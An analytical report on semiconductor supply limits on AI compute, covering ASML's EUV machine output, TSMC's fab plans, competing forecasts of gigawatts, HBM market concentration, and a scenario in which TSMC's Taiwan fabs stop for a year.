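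A ceiling measured in gigawatts can be misleading when chips become more efficient. If a new chip does the same work with 30% less power, each gigawatt powers more chips and requires more wafers, so the ceiling falls from 207 GW to 145 GW. The amount of computing stays the same because EUV machines limit the number of wafers and do not directly affect power. If each chip instead does twice as much work at the same power, the ceiling stays at 207 GW and the amount of computing doubles. At Rubin's efficiency, 207 GW is about 630 million H100-equivalents a year, roughly 40 times all the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, so the ceiling would still allow very fast growth.

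High-NA EUV machines, ASML's newest, have a larger numerical aperture and in practice can print lines about 16 nm apart, compared with about 26 nm for standard EUV. They could replace two exposures with one on the finest layers. ASML announced in *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) that Intel was using them for some layers of a processor on its 18A process. But Wei said in October that TSMC would start using them in 2030, when he expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough, so they will save few exposures on AI chips before then.

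### ASML's expansion since March

ASML has raised its plans since Patel made his estimate. On its July 2026 earnings call, executives said the company was preparing to build about 30% more of its key machines in 2027, and about 30% more again in 2028, in its existing cleanrooms (Hsiao, 2026, *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint*). Starting from Patel's 70 machines in 2026, that would give about 91 in 2027 and 118 in 2028, whereas he had expected 80 in 2027 and just over 100 by 2030. After meeting ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, JPMorgan analysts gave a similar figure of more than 110 EUV machines in 2028 (Insider Monkey, *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates*).

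The extra machines raise the ceiling only modestly, because each year's output adds to a large existing stock. If ASML made 118 machines in both 2028 and 2029, chipmakers would have about 670 at the end of 2029, compared with 605 on Patel's schedule. If its output grew by another 30% in 2029, they would have about 710. Either way, the ceiling for 2030 returns to around 200 GW, so Patel's figure is about right, but for a different reason from the one he gave.

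In October ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would still "not fully meet the demand of our customers". According to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026), he was looking for ways to go beyond the 30% increase planned for 2028, and some customers wanted to place orders for 2029 and even 2030. ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September. The early orders are so far only expressions of interest, but if placed they could matter as much as the campus, because they would give Zeiss and the smaller suppliers a reason to expand before 2028.

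ASML's new campus and its prices support its statement that it has more customers than it can serve, a claim any company would like to make to investors. Hsiao reports that ASML now sees room to raise prices across its equipment and plans to do so, despite resistance from TSMC. In March, Patel said that ASML had never charged more than the improvement in its machines justified. A change in that policy is a sign that the machines have become scarcer than he expected for 2026 or 2027.

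### Fabs, nodes and missing tools

Lithography machines need cleanrooms, and a new fab takes two to three years to build, so a fab that is to produce many wafers in 2030 has to start construction by about 2027. According to 张, TSMC had almost 20 fabs under construction in October 2026 and planned 13 advanced and packaging fabs in Taiwan and five or six more abroad over the next few years. It expects its annual 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027. In July it had raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion to $265 billion, but Wei said the schedule for those fabs would depend on the market.

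Developing a new node takes even longer, five to seven years by Wei's estimate. A company that began in December 2026 would reach volume production between late 2031 and late 2033, so chipmakers are already developing the nodes they will use in 2030. TSMC's will include A14, which the company says is due in 2028, and its successors A13 and A12, both due in 2029.

Given these lead times, TSMC's plans are unusually large by its own standards. 박 reports that TSMC told investors in October that its capacity had historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year. By Patel's numbers, the world's stock of EUV machines would grow by about 20% a year, far below the 2.5-fold annual growth in AI compute sales. Once AI companies could no longer take machines from other users, most of their compute growth would have to come from better chips.

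TSMC's statements about tools have become less confident. In July its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said the company expected no bottlenecks to its expansion because it worked with tool suppliers well in advance. Wei had already listed equipment among the industry's bottlenecks in June, along with power, chip capacity and upstream suppliers, according to Chen (2026), *TSMC says AI demand is straining entire supply chain, not just chipmakers*. In October Huang again said the company planned early, but he acknowledged that equipment supply was tight and did not repeat that he expected no bottlenecks.

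By December Wei was publicly blaming equipment vendors for TSMC's wafer shortage, saying they "did not give us enough tools" (Edser, 2026, *'They did not give us enough tools'*). TechSpot's *TSMC's CEO jokes that chip shortage is the fault of ASML* (2026) describes this as a joke aimed at ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research. Wei had a reason to blame suppliers, since he was explaining to customers why they could not have more wafers, but the joke matches what ASML says about its own supply. TSMC's capital spending also fell from $15.7 billion in the second quarter to $13.8 billion in the third, while it raised its revenue forecast. Late deliveries could explain the drop, though quarterly spending often varies.

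The main limit on advanced chip output seems to have shifted from cleanroom space to EUV machines during 2026. In March, Chiam and colleagues named cleanroom space as the limit on 3 nm output. In June, Bill Chiu, head of the Taiwanese supplier Gudeng, said that getting EUV machines was a bigger constraint than building fabs (Huang, 2026, *Gudeng flags EUV supply constraints as advanced-chip expansion accelerates*). Gudeng makes the containers that protect EUV masks, so Chiu knows this market well and also benefits from interest in it.

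Other chipmaking tools besides EUV machines are also in short supply. Every wafer needs hundreds of deposition and etching steps, which use machines from companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. *Chip equipment makers face waits of up to 40 months* (Wang, 2026) reported in September 2026 that shortages of specialised parts were delaying equipment deliveries. A toolmaker that ordered one of the slowest parts that month would receive it in January 2030. These delays are evidence against the idea that ASML is the last remaining limit, but they support the broader point that money cannot quickly remove every shortage in chipmaking.

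### Why other forecasts are lower

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, estimates that the world will have about 370 GW of AI data centres by 2031, up from about 30 GW at the start of 2026. That is the total installed, while Patel's 200 GW is one year's production. In the forecast, compute growth slows from 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, so about 74 GW would be added in the last year.

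Europe 2031 started from an April 2025 forecast of 435 GW by 2030 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and lowered it mainly because of EUV. It calculates that about 700 machines could make 780 to 870 GW of AI chips from 2026 onwards, or 390 to 430 GW if half their capacity went to AI. Adding up the output of Patel's machines year by year gives 700 to 780 GW by the end of 2030, so 780 to 870 GW is reasonable for a period that runs into 2031. The forecast puts about 15% of the compute in China, which has no EUV machines. If China made all of those chips itself, the rest of the world would need about 315 GW of EUV output, well within the limit.

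The starting point is less certain. Epoch AI's figures for chips and OpenAI's power use imply about 18 GW at the end of 2025, which would grow to roughly 220 GW in 2031 at the same rates.

Enverus, an energy-data company, is far more pessimistic. Its base case in *The Binding Constraint* (Haubert, 2026) has AI chip production rising from 1.2 GW in 2023 to 25 GW a year by 2030, with a range of 18 to 35 GW. Enverus estimates that AI used 20 to 25% of the world's EUV passes in 2025 and will use about 30% in 2030. It assumes that other customers have already committed to most of the leading-edge capacity, so AI has to grow mainly through new machines.

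Most of the eightfold gap between Enverus and Patel comes from a few assumptions. If AI gets 30% of the passes, Patel's ceiling falls to 62 GW, and assuming 600 machines instead of 700 lowers it further to 53 GW. The two may also measure power differently. An H100 draws 0.7 kW on its own but more than a kilowatt with its share of the server. If Enverus counts only the chips, 53 GW of data centre power corresponds to about 37 GW of chip power, just above the top of Enverus's range.

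Enverus's base case of 25 GW still looks too low. AI's 3 nm wafers for 2026 would already fill about 20 GW of data centres, and Blackwell chips add to that, so the forecast implies little growth in four years. The 30% share it assumes for AI is also hard to reconcile with how quickly AI has taken over TSMC's 3 nm lines. Phone makers' contracts will run out well before 2030, and AI chip designers can afford to pay far more than phone makers for EUV time, because $1.2 billion of machines supports a $50 billion data centre.

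The cost of the data centres explains more of the difference than the machines do. The table uses Patel's $50 billion per gigawatt.

| Estimate | Gigawatts added per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel's ceiling, with every machine serving AI | 200 | $10 trillion |
| Europe 2031, in the final year | 74 | $3.7 trillion |
| Altman's target for OpenAI | 52 | $2.6 trillion |
| Enverus, base case for 2030 | 25 | $1.3 trillion |

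The industry now spends about $1 trillion a year. EUV machines can become the main limit on AI compute only if spending rises several-fold. Patel calculates a ceiling but doesn't forecast that anyone will spend enough to reach it. If spending doubled in both 2027 and 2028, it would reach $4 trillion, enough for 80 GW a year. AI would then need more than 30% of the machines even in 2030, and a larger share in 2028, when there will be fewer of them. Patel's date of 2028 or 2029 for the machines becoming the main limit is therefore plausible if spending keeps doubling. If spending grows by a third each year, it will reach about $3.2 trillion in 2030, enough for 63 GW, which about a third of the EUV machines could supply.

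## Few suppliers and the effect of losing one

The limit on EUV machines applies to all chipmakers combined. The supply premise also holds that AI companies could not quickly replace their main source of advanced logic chips if they lost it. The usual evidence for this is TSMC's market share, which does not show how long replacement would take or how much work the chips already installed could do in the meantime.

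### Measuring concentration

A market is concentrated when a few companies make most of the output. The usual measure is the Herfindahl index, which sums the squares of the companies' percentage shares. A single seller scores 100², or 10,000, and a hundred equal sellers score 100. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. American competition authorities treat markets that score above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

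Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced logic chips. If one rival made the other 10%, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration would be 90² + 10² = 8,200. If two rivals made 5% each, it would be 8,150, so how rivals split the remaining 10% hardly affects it. Either score is equivalent to a market of about 1.2 equal-sized companies.

HBM is less concentrated, and the index has fallen quickly. The revenue shares in the table come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026).

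| | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 64% | 15% | 21% | 4,762 | 2.1 |
| Q1 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% | 4,246 | 2.4 |
| Q2 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% | 3,913 | 2.6 |

Samsung's share of the HBM market rose from 21% to 33% in a single quarter. *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026) explains that Samsung built its HBM4 from a newer generation of DRAM than its rivals used, and made the base die in its own 4 nm fab. SK Hynix also had trouble with the data signals in its HBM4, which delayed customers' approval, and it moved some capacity to ordinary DRAM.

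It is unclear whether Samsung or SK Hynix is now the largest HBM supplier. The investment bank Bernstein estimated that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter, with HBM sales of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). Bernstein based this on export statistics from the Korean provinces where the two companies make HBM. Its growth rates of 33% for Samsung and 11% for SK Hynix imply nearly equal sales in the second quarter, but Counterpoint Research put SK Hynix about 50% ahead in that quarter. Applying Bernstein's growth rates to Counterpoint's shares would leave SK Hynix ahead.

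The index also treats companies as independent, which they may not be. Samsung and SK Hynix both make their HBM in South Korea, and a war or blockade there would stop production at both. Counting them as one supplier with 83% of the market raises the HBM index to about 7,200, not far below the figure for logic.

### Concentrated but plentiful, scattered but scarce

The concentration index measures how many companies share a market, but scarcity depends on supply relative to demand. In 2025, advanced logic was far more concentrated than high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but AI companies could still get more of it by outbidding phone and PC makers. They were already buying nearly all the HBM that its three makers produced.

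Ordinary DRAM has become very scarce in 2026, even though its supply is less concentrated than that of HBM or logic. Its concentration index is about 2,800, lower than theirs because a fourth company, China's CXMT, has about 9% of the market. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026) reports that DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 4.7 times as high as a year earlier, while shipments grew by only about 4%. If both figures cover the same twelve months, the average price rose to about 4.5 times its earlier level. HBM revenue only about doubled, although long contracts may have held its price down.

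The supply of power-management chips may also be under pressure, even though many companies run the old nodes that make them. In July 2026 Wei named these chips as an exception to the generally weak demand for mature chips. ASML, by contrast, has a monopoly on EUV machines, which gives that market the maximum concentration score of 10,000. But if ASML stopped deliveries, fabs could keep using the machines they already have for as long as they could maintain them.

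### How long a replacement would take

The effect of losing a supplier depends less on the index than on how many others can make the part, how long they would need to take over the largest supplier's work, and how much stock is available until then.

| Stage | Companies able to supply it | Time for others to replace the largest | Stock on hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel as partial alternatives | 3 to 5 years | 10 to 16 weeks of dies between the fab and the buyer |
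| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Until 2028 or later | About 2 weeks at Nvidia in January 2026 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor, Intel | 3 to 4 years | About 8 weeks of packaged chips on their way to buyers |

The range for logic comes from Wei's estimates of how long a customer needs to change foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs). The HBM date reflects Counterpoint's view, which 凤凰网 reports, that most of the large new memory fabs will not start production until 2028. Samsung could not fill a gap before then from spare capacity. It told investors in October that it had already sold all the HBM it will make in 2027 and that large customers were still asking for more (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 물량 완판...고객사 추가 공급 요청 지속*).

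The packaging figure is a rough calculation. DIGITIMES expects firms other than TSMC to package 3.7 million of the 26 million high-end accelerators in 2027, so they would need about seven times that capacity to package them all. TSMC's annual capacity growth has ranged from two-thirds to slightly more than a doubling, and at that pace a sevenfold increase would take about three to four years.

The stocks are mostly goods moving from one production step to the next, so they help only if the later steps keep running. TSMC held 82 days of inventory at the end of September, but much of it was probably unfinished wafers, which a stopped fab could not complete.

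### If TSMC's fabs in Taiwan stopped for a year

If an earthquake, a blockade or a loss of power shut down every TSMC plant in Taiwan for a year from 1 January 2027, TSMC would immediately lose all of its leading-edge production. It will not make 3 nm wafers in volume outside Taiwan until the third quarter of 2027, and it is increasing its 2 nm output at two sites in Taiwan.

A stoppage would cut the supply of new chips, but the chips already in data centres would keep running. Most installed AI chips are new, however. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if no chip ever wore out. If sales grow 2.5-fold each year, those two years account for 84%. The total amount of compute therefore depends on new production far more than the number of cars in a country does.

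The size of the loss follows from the growth rates given earlier. The world had about 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If that stock had grown 3.3-fold during the year, chipmakers had added about 11 million. Growth of 2.5 times a year, which is close to a doubling every nine months, then gives additions of about 28 million in 2026, 70 million in 2027 and 175 million in 2028. (Epoch AI expects 23 million from Nvidia alone in 2026, so 28 million for everyone is plausible and perhaps a little low.)

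The dies that had already left the fabs would keep shipments going for 10 to 16 weeks, or about one quarter. After that, the table assumes four quarters without new chips. If TSMC could not install new tools during the stoppage, output would restart at its old level and grow from there. If it could, output might return directly to the path it would have followed without the interruption.

| Installed compute, in millions of H100-equivalents | No stoppage | Stoppage, then growth from the old level | Stoppage, then output back on its former path |
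|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| End of 2027 | 114 | 56 | 56 |
| End of 2028 | 289 | 114 | 201 |

The world would add 58 million fewer H100-equivalents in 2027, a shortfall larger than everything it had installed by the end of 2026. Compute would grow 1.3-fold during the year instead of 2.6-fold, losing about three-quarters of its growth on a logarithmic scale. In the middle column, compute stays exactly one year behind after that.

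A few chips would still come from outside Taiwan. TSMC's first Arizona fab makes chips of the 5 nm family, with a capacity announced in 2020 of 20,000 wafers a month. At that rate, a year's wafers would be enough for about 4.8 million accelerators of Blackwell's size, or 12 million H100-equivalents, if phone and PC makers got none of them. Packaging would then become the limit, because the 3.7 million accelerators that other firms are due to package in 2027 would provide only about 9 million H100-equivalents. ASE and its subsidiary SPIL have more than half of the capacity that they and Amkor offer for this work, but they are Taiwanese companies and would probably stop too. Arizona might therefore replace 5% to 15% of the year's normal additions.

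### When AI companies would notice

Rents for existing chips would probably rise within days, because everyone would know that the supply of new ones was going to stop. But AI companies' capacity would keep growing until the middle of 2027, since finished accelerators would reach buyers until about April and data-centre builders would need some weeks to assemble and install the last racks.

AI companies that lost a supplier would keep the compute they already had. OpenAI mostly rents its chips on long contracts, so a chip stays in its fleet for several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The capacity it adds each year roughly follows Nvidia's sales, with some delay for installation, and those additions would stop.

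AI companies could also outbid other users for existing chips, but there would not be enough of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI that add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 38% of the world's stock. If their share was the same a year later, they would have about 17 million. To grow 2.6-fold in 2027, as they would have without the stoppage, they would need 43 million of the 56 million in existence, leaving less than a quarter for banks, governments, cloud customers and the advertising systems of Google and Meta.

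Research would probably suffer more than these totals suggest. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. If its total compute grew 1.3-fold while the compute serving users doubled, research compute would fall by about 40%.

Better algorithms would make up for part of the loss. If the compute needed for a given result kept falling 2.8-fold a year, effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold in 2027 instead of 7.3-fold. That is almost two-thirds of the normal rate on a logarithmic scale, so progress would slow sharply but continue. The estimate is optimistic because researchers would have less compute for testing new algorithms.

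### If one HBM maker stopped instead

The Swiss bank UBS expects Samsung to supply 41% of HBM by capacity in 2027 and SK Hynix 39%, according to 권. If Samsung's HBM lines stopped for the same year, the effect would reach buyers at about the same time. Chip designers have to buy the memory at least eight weeks before an accelerator ships, and Nvidia held only about two weeks' supply beyond that.

If every accelerator needed its usual amount of HBM, shipments would fall by 41% from the second quarter onward. The world would end 2027 with 90 million H100-equivalents instead of 114 million. Installed compute would double over the year, compared with a 1.3-fold increase if TSMC's Taiwanese fabs stopped.

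The actual loss would probably be smaller, because the remaining makers could convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. HBM4 takes nearly four times as much wafer area per bit, so replacing 41% of the 35 billion gigabits that AI needed in 2026 would use the capacity for about 57 billion gigabits of ordinary DRAM. That is about 15% of all DRAM demand, and far more in 2027, when AI will need more memory. Phone and server makers would have to give up that DRAM during the worst shortage in years, and many of the lines belong to Samsung itself. Stacking and testing lines would also need to expand. Samsung's rise shows that a tenth of the market can shift between suppliers in a quarter, although Samsung had prepared for months beforehand.

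An HBM supplier is easier to replace than a logic supplier, partly because stacks from different makers follow a common standard for size and connections, and Nvidia tests several makers' stacks for the same accelerator. Logic designers fit every circuit to the transistors and wiring rules of one company's process, so Samsung could not make the same chip from Nvidia's existing Rubin design.

SK Hynix, one of the HBM makers, has TSMC make the base dies for its HBM4, so a stoppage in Taiwan would affect memory as well as logic. The effect on memory would hardly matter during the stoppage, because there would be few logic dies to pair with the memory, but it could delay the recovery.

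### Fabs outside Taiwan

TSMC's fabs outside Taiwan are the closest alternative to its Taiwanese ones, because customers can move a design between TSMC fabs far more easily than to a rival. The second Arizona fab will be TSMC's first outside Taiwan to make 3 nm wafers. If it matched the 20,000 wafers a month announced for the first Arizona fab, it would increase TSMC's mid-2026 3 nm capacity by about an eighth.

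In the longer term, TSMC's $265 billion programme in Arizona includes packaging plants and fabs for 2 nm and newer nodes, and Wei said in October that the company had sent teams to evaluate Texas too. According to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese summary of the January earnings call, TSMC expects a significant share of its 2 nm capacity to be in the United States but Taiwan to remain its main base. Only about 30% of the plants it plans to build over the next few years will be abroad.

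TSMC told investors that new overseas fabs will reduce its gross margin by three to four percentage points in the coming years. On the $53 billion of revenue it expects in the fourth quarter of 2026, that would be about $1.6 billion to $2.1 billion of gross profit per quarter. The fabs would protect AI companies against an earthquake in Taiwan but not against a mistake by TSMC, such as a faulty new process. They also leave the Herfindahl index unchanged, because it is calculated from each company's market share, regardless of where its fabs are.

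### Samsung, Intel and the five-year argument

On the July earnings call, an analyst asked Wei whether Samsung, with its huge memory profits, and Intel, with support from the American government, might take TSMC's customers. Wei replied that moving to a new foundry takes about five years, because a chip designer has to learn the new process, make test chips, work with the foundry on the problems, and then wait for it to prepare capacity and increase output.

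There are several reasons to discount this. Wei was reassuring investors about his rivals, and the stages he described in January add up to three to five years, so his July figure is at the top of that range. Part of the time goes on preparing capacity, and Samsung and Intel already have working fabs. The analyst said that several American companies were already engaging with them, and a company that began test chips in 2025 will have done some of the work by December 2026.

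TSMC's behaviour suggests that it takes its competitors more seriously than Wei's answer implied. He told analysts in October that TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others, and the company is building extra 3 nm fabs, against its usual practice. The fabs should be profitable in any case, so they are weak evidence that TSMC fears competitors. But if customers really needed five years to leave, TSMC would risk little by letting them wait.

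The two rivals' records give Wei's estimate some support. Intel took most of a decade to win its first public commitment from an outside customer for its EMIB packaging, which is simpler to adopt than a new logic process. Shilov reported in November 2026 that yields on 18A, Intel's newest process, had reached 70%, but that figure is hard to interpret without a die size. If it applies to laptop chips of 100 square millimetres, the simple yield formula used earlier implies that only about 6% of 800-square-millimetre dies would be free of flaws. Designers could use some of the others by switching off damaged parts, or build an accelerator from smaller dies.

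The evidence for Samsung is stronger. Its 4 nm fab makes the base dies for its HBM4 memory, which runs at 11.7 gigabits per second per connection, so its advanced logic already works in volume inside AI accelerators. However, a base die mostly moves data and is much smaller than Rubin's compute dies. Making base dies well is encouraging, but it does not show that Samsung could produce large compute dies at a yield Nvidia would accept.

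By Wei's estimates, a chip designer that signed with Samsung or Intel in December 2026 would have chips in volume between late 2029 and late 2031. Even late 2029 is too late to help with the present shortage or a stoppage in 2027, but it is early enough to matter for forecasts of AI compute in 2030. The claim that nobody can replace TSMC is therefore strong for the next two or three years and much weaker after that.

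### TeraFab

TeraFab, a chipmaking project started by Tesla and SpaceX, has money and a guaranteed customer in Elon Musk's companies, but no process of its own that is known to work at the leading edge. By Wei's figures, a newcomer that developed such a process would need five to seven years to reach volume production, and its engineers would lack the experience that TSMC's have gained from doing this many times.

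Musk may not want to wait that long. Wei said in October that TSMC was discussing whether it could use TeraFab's capacity. The talks were still open and several kinds of partnership were possible, but Wei insisted that TSMC would have to operate any such plant, 张 reports. A deal on those terms could add leading-edge wafers sooner than TeraFab could alone, because the fab would use a proven process. TSMC, which already makes 90% of advanced logic, would also run one more fab.
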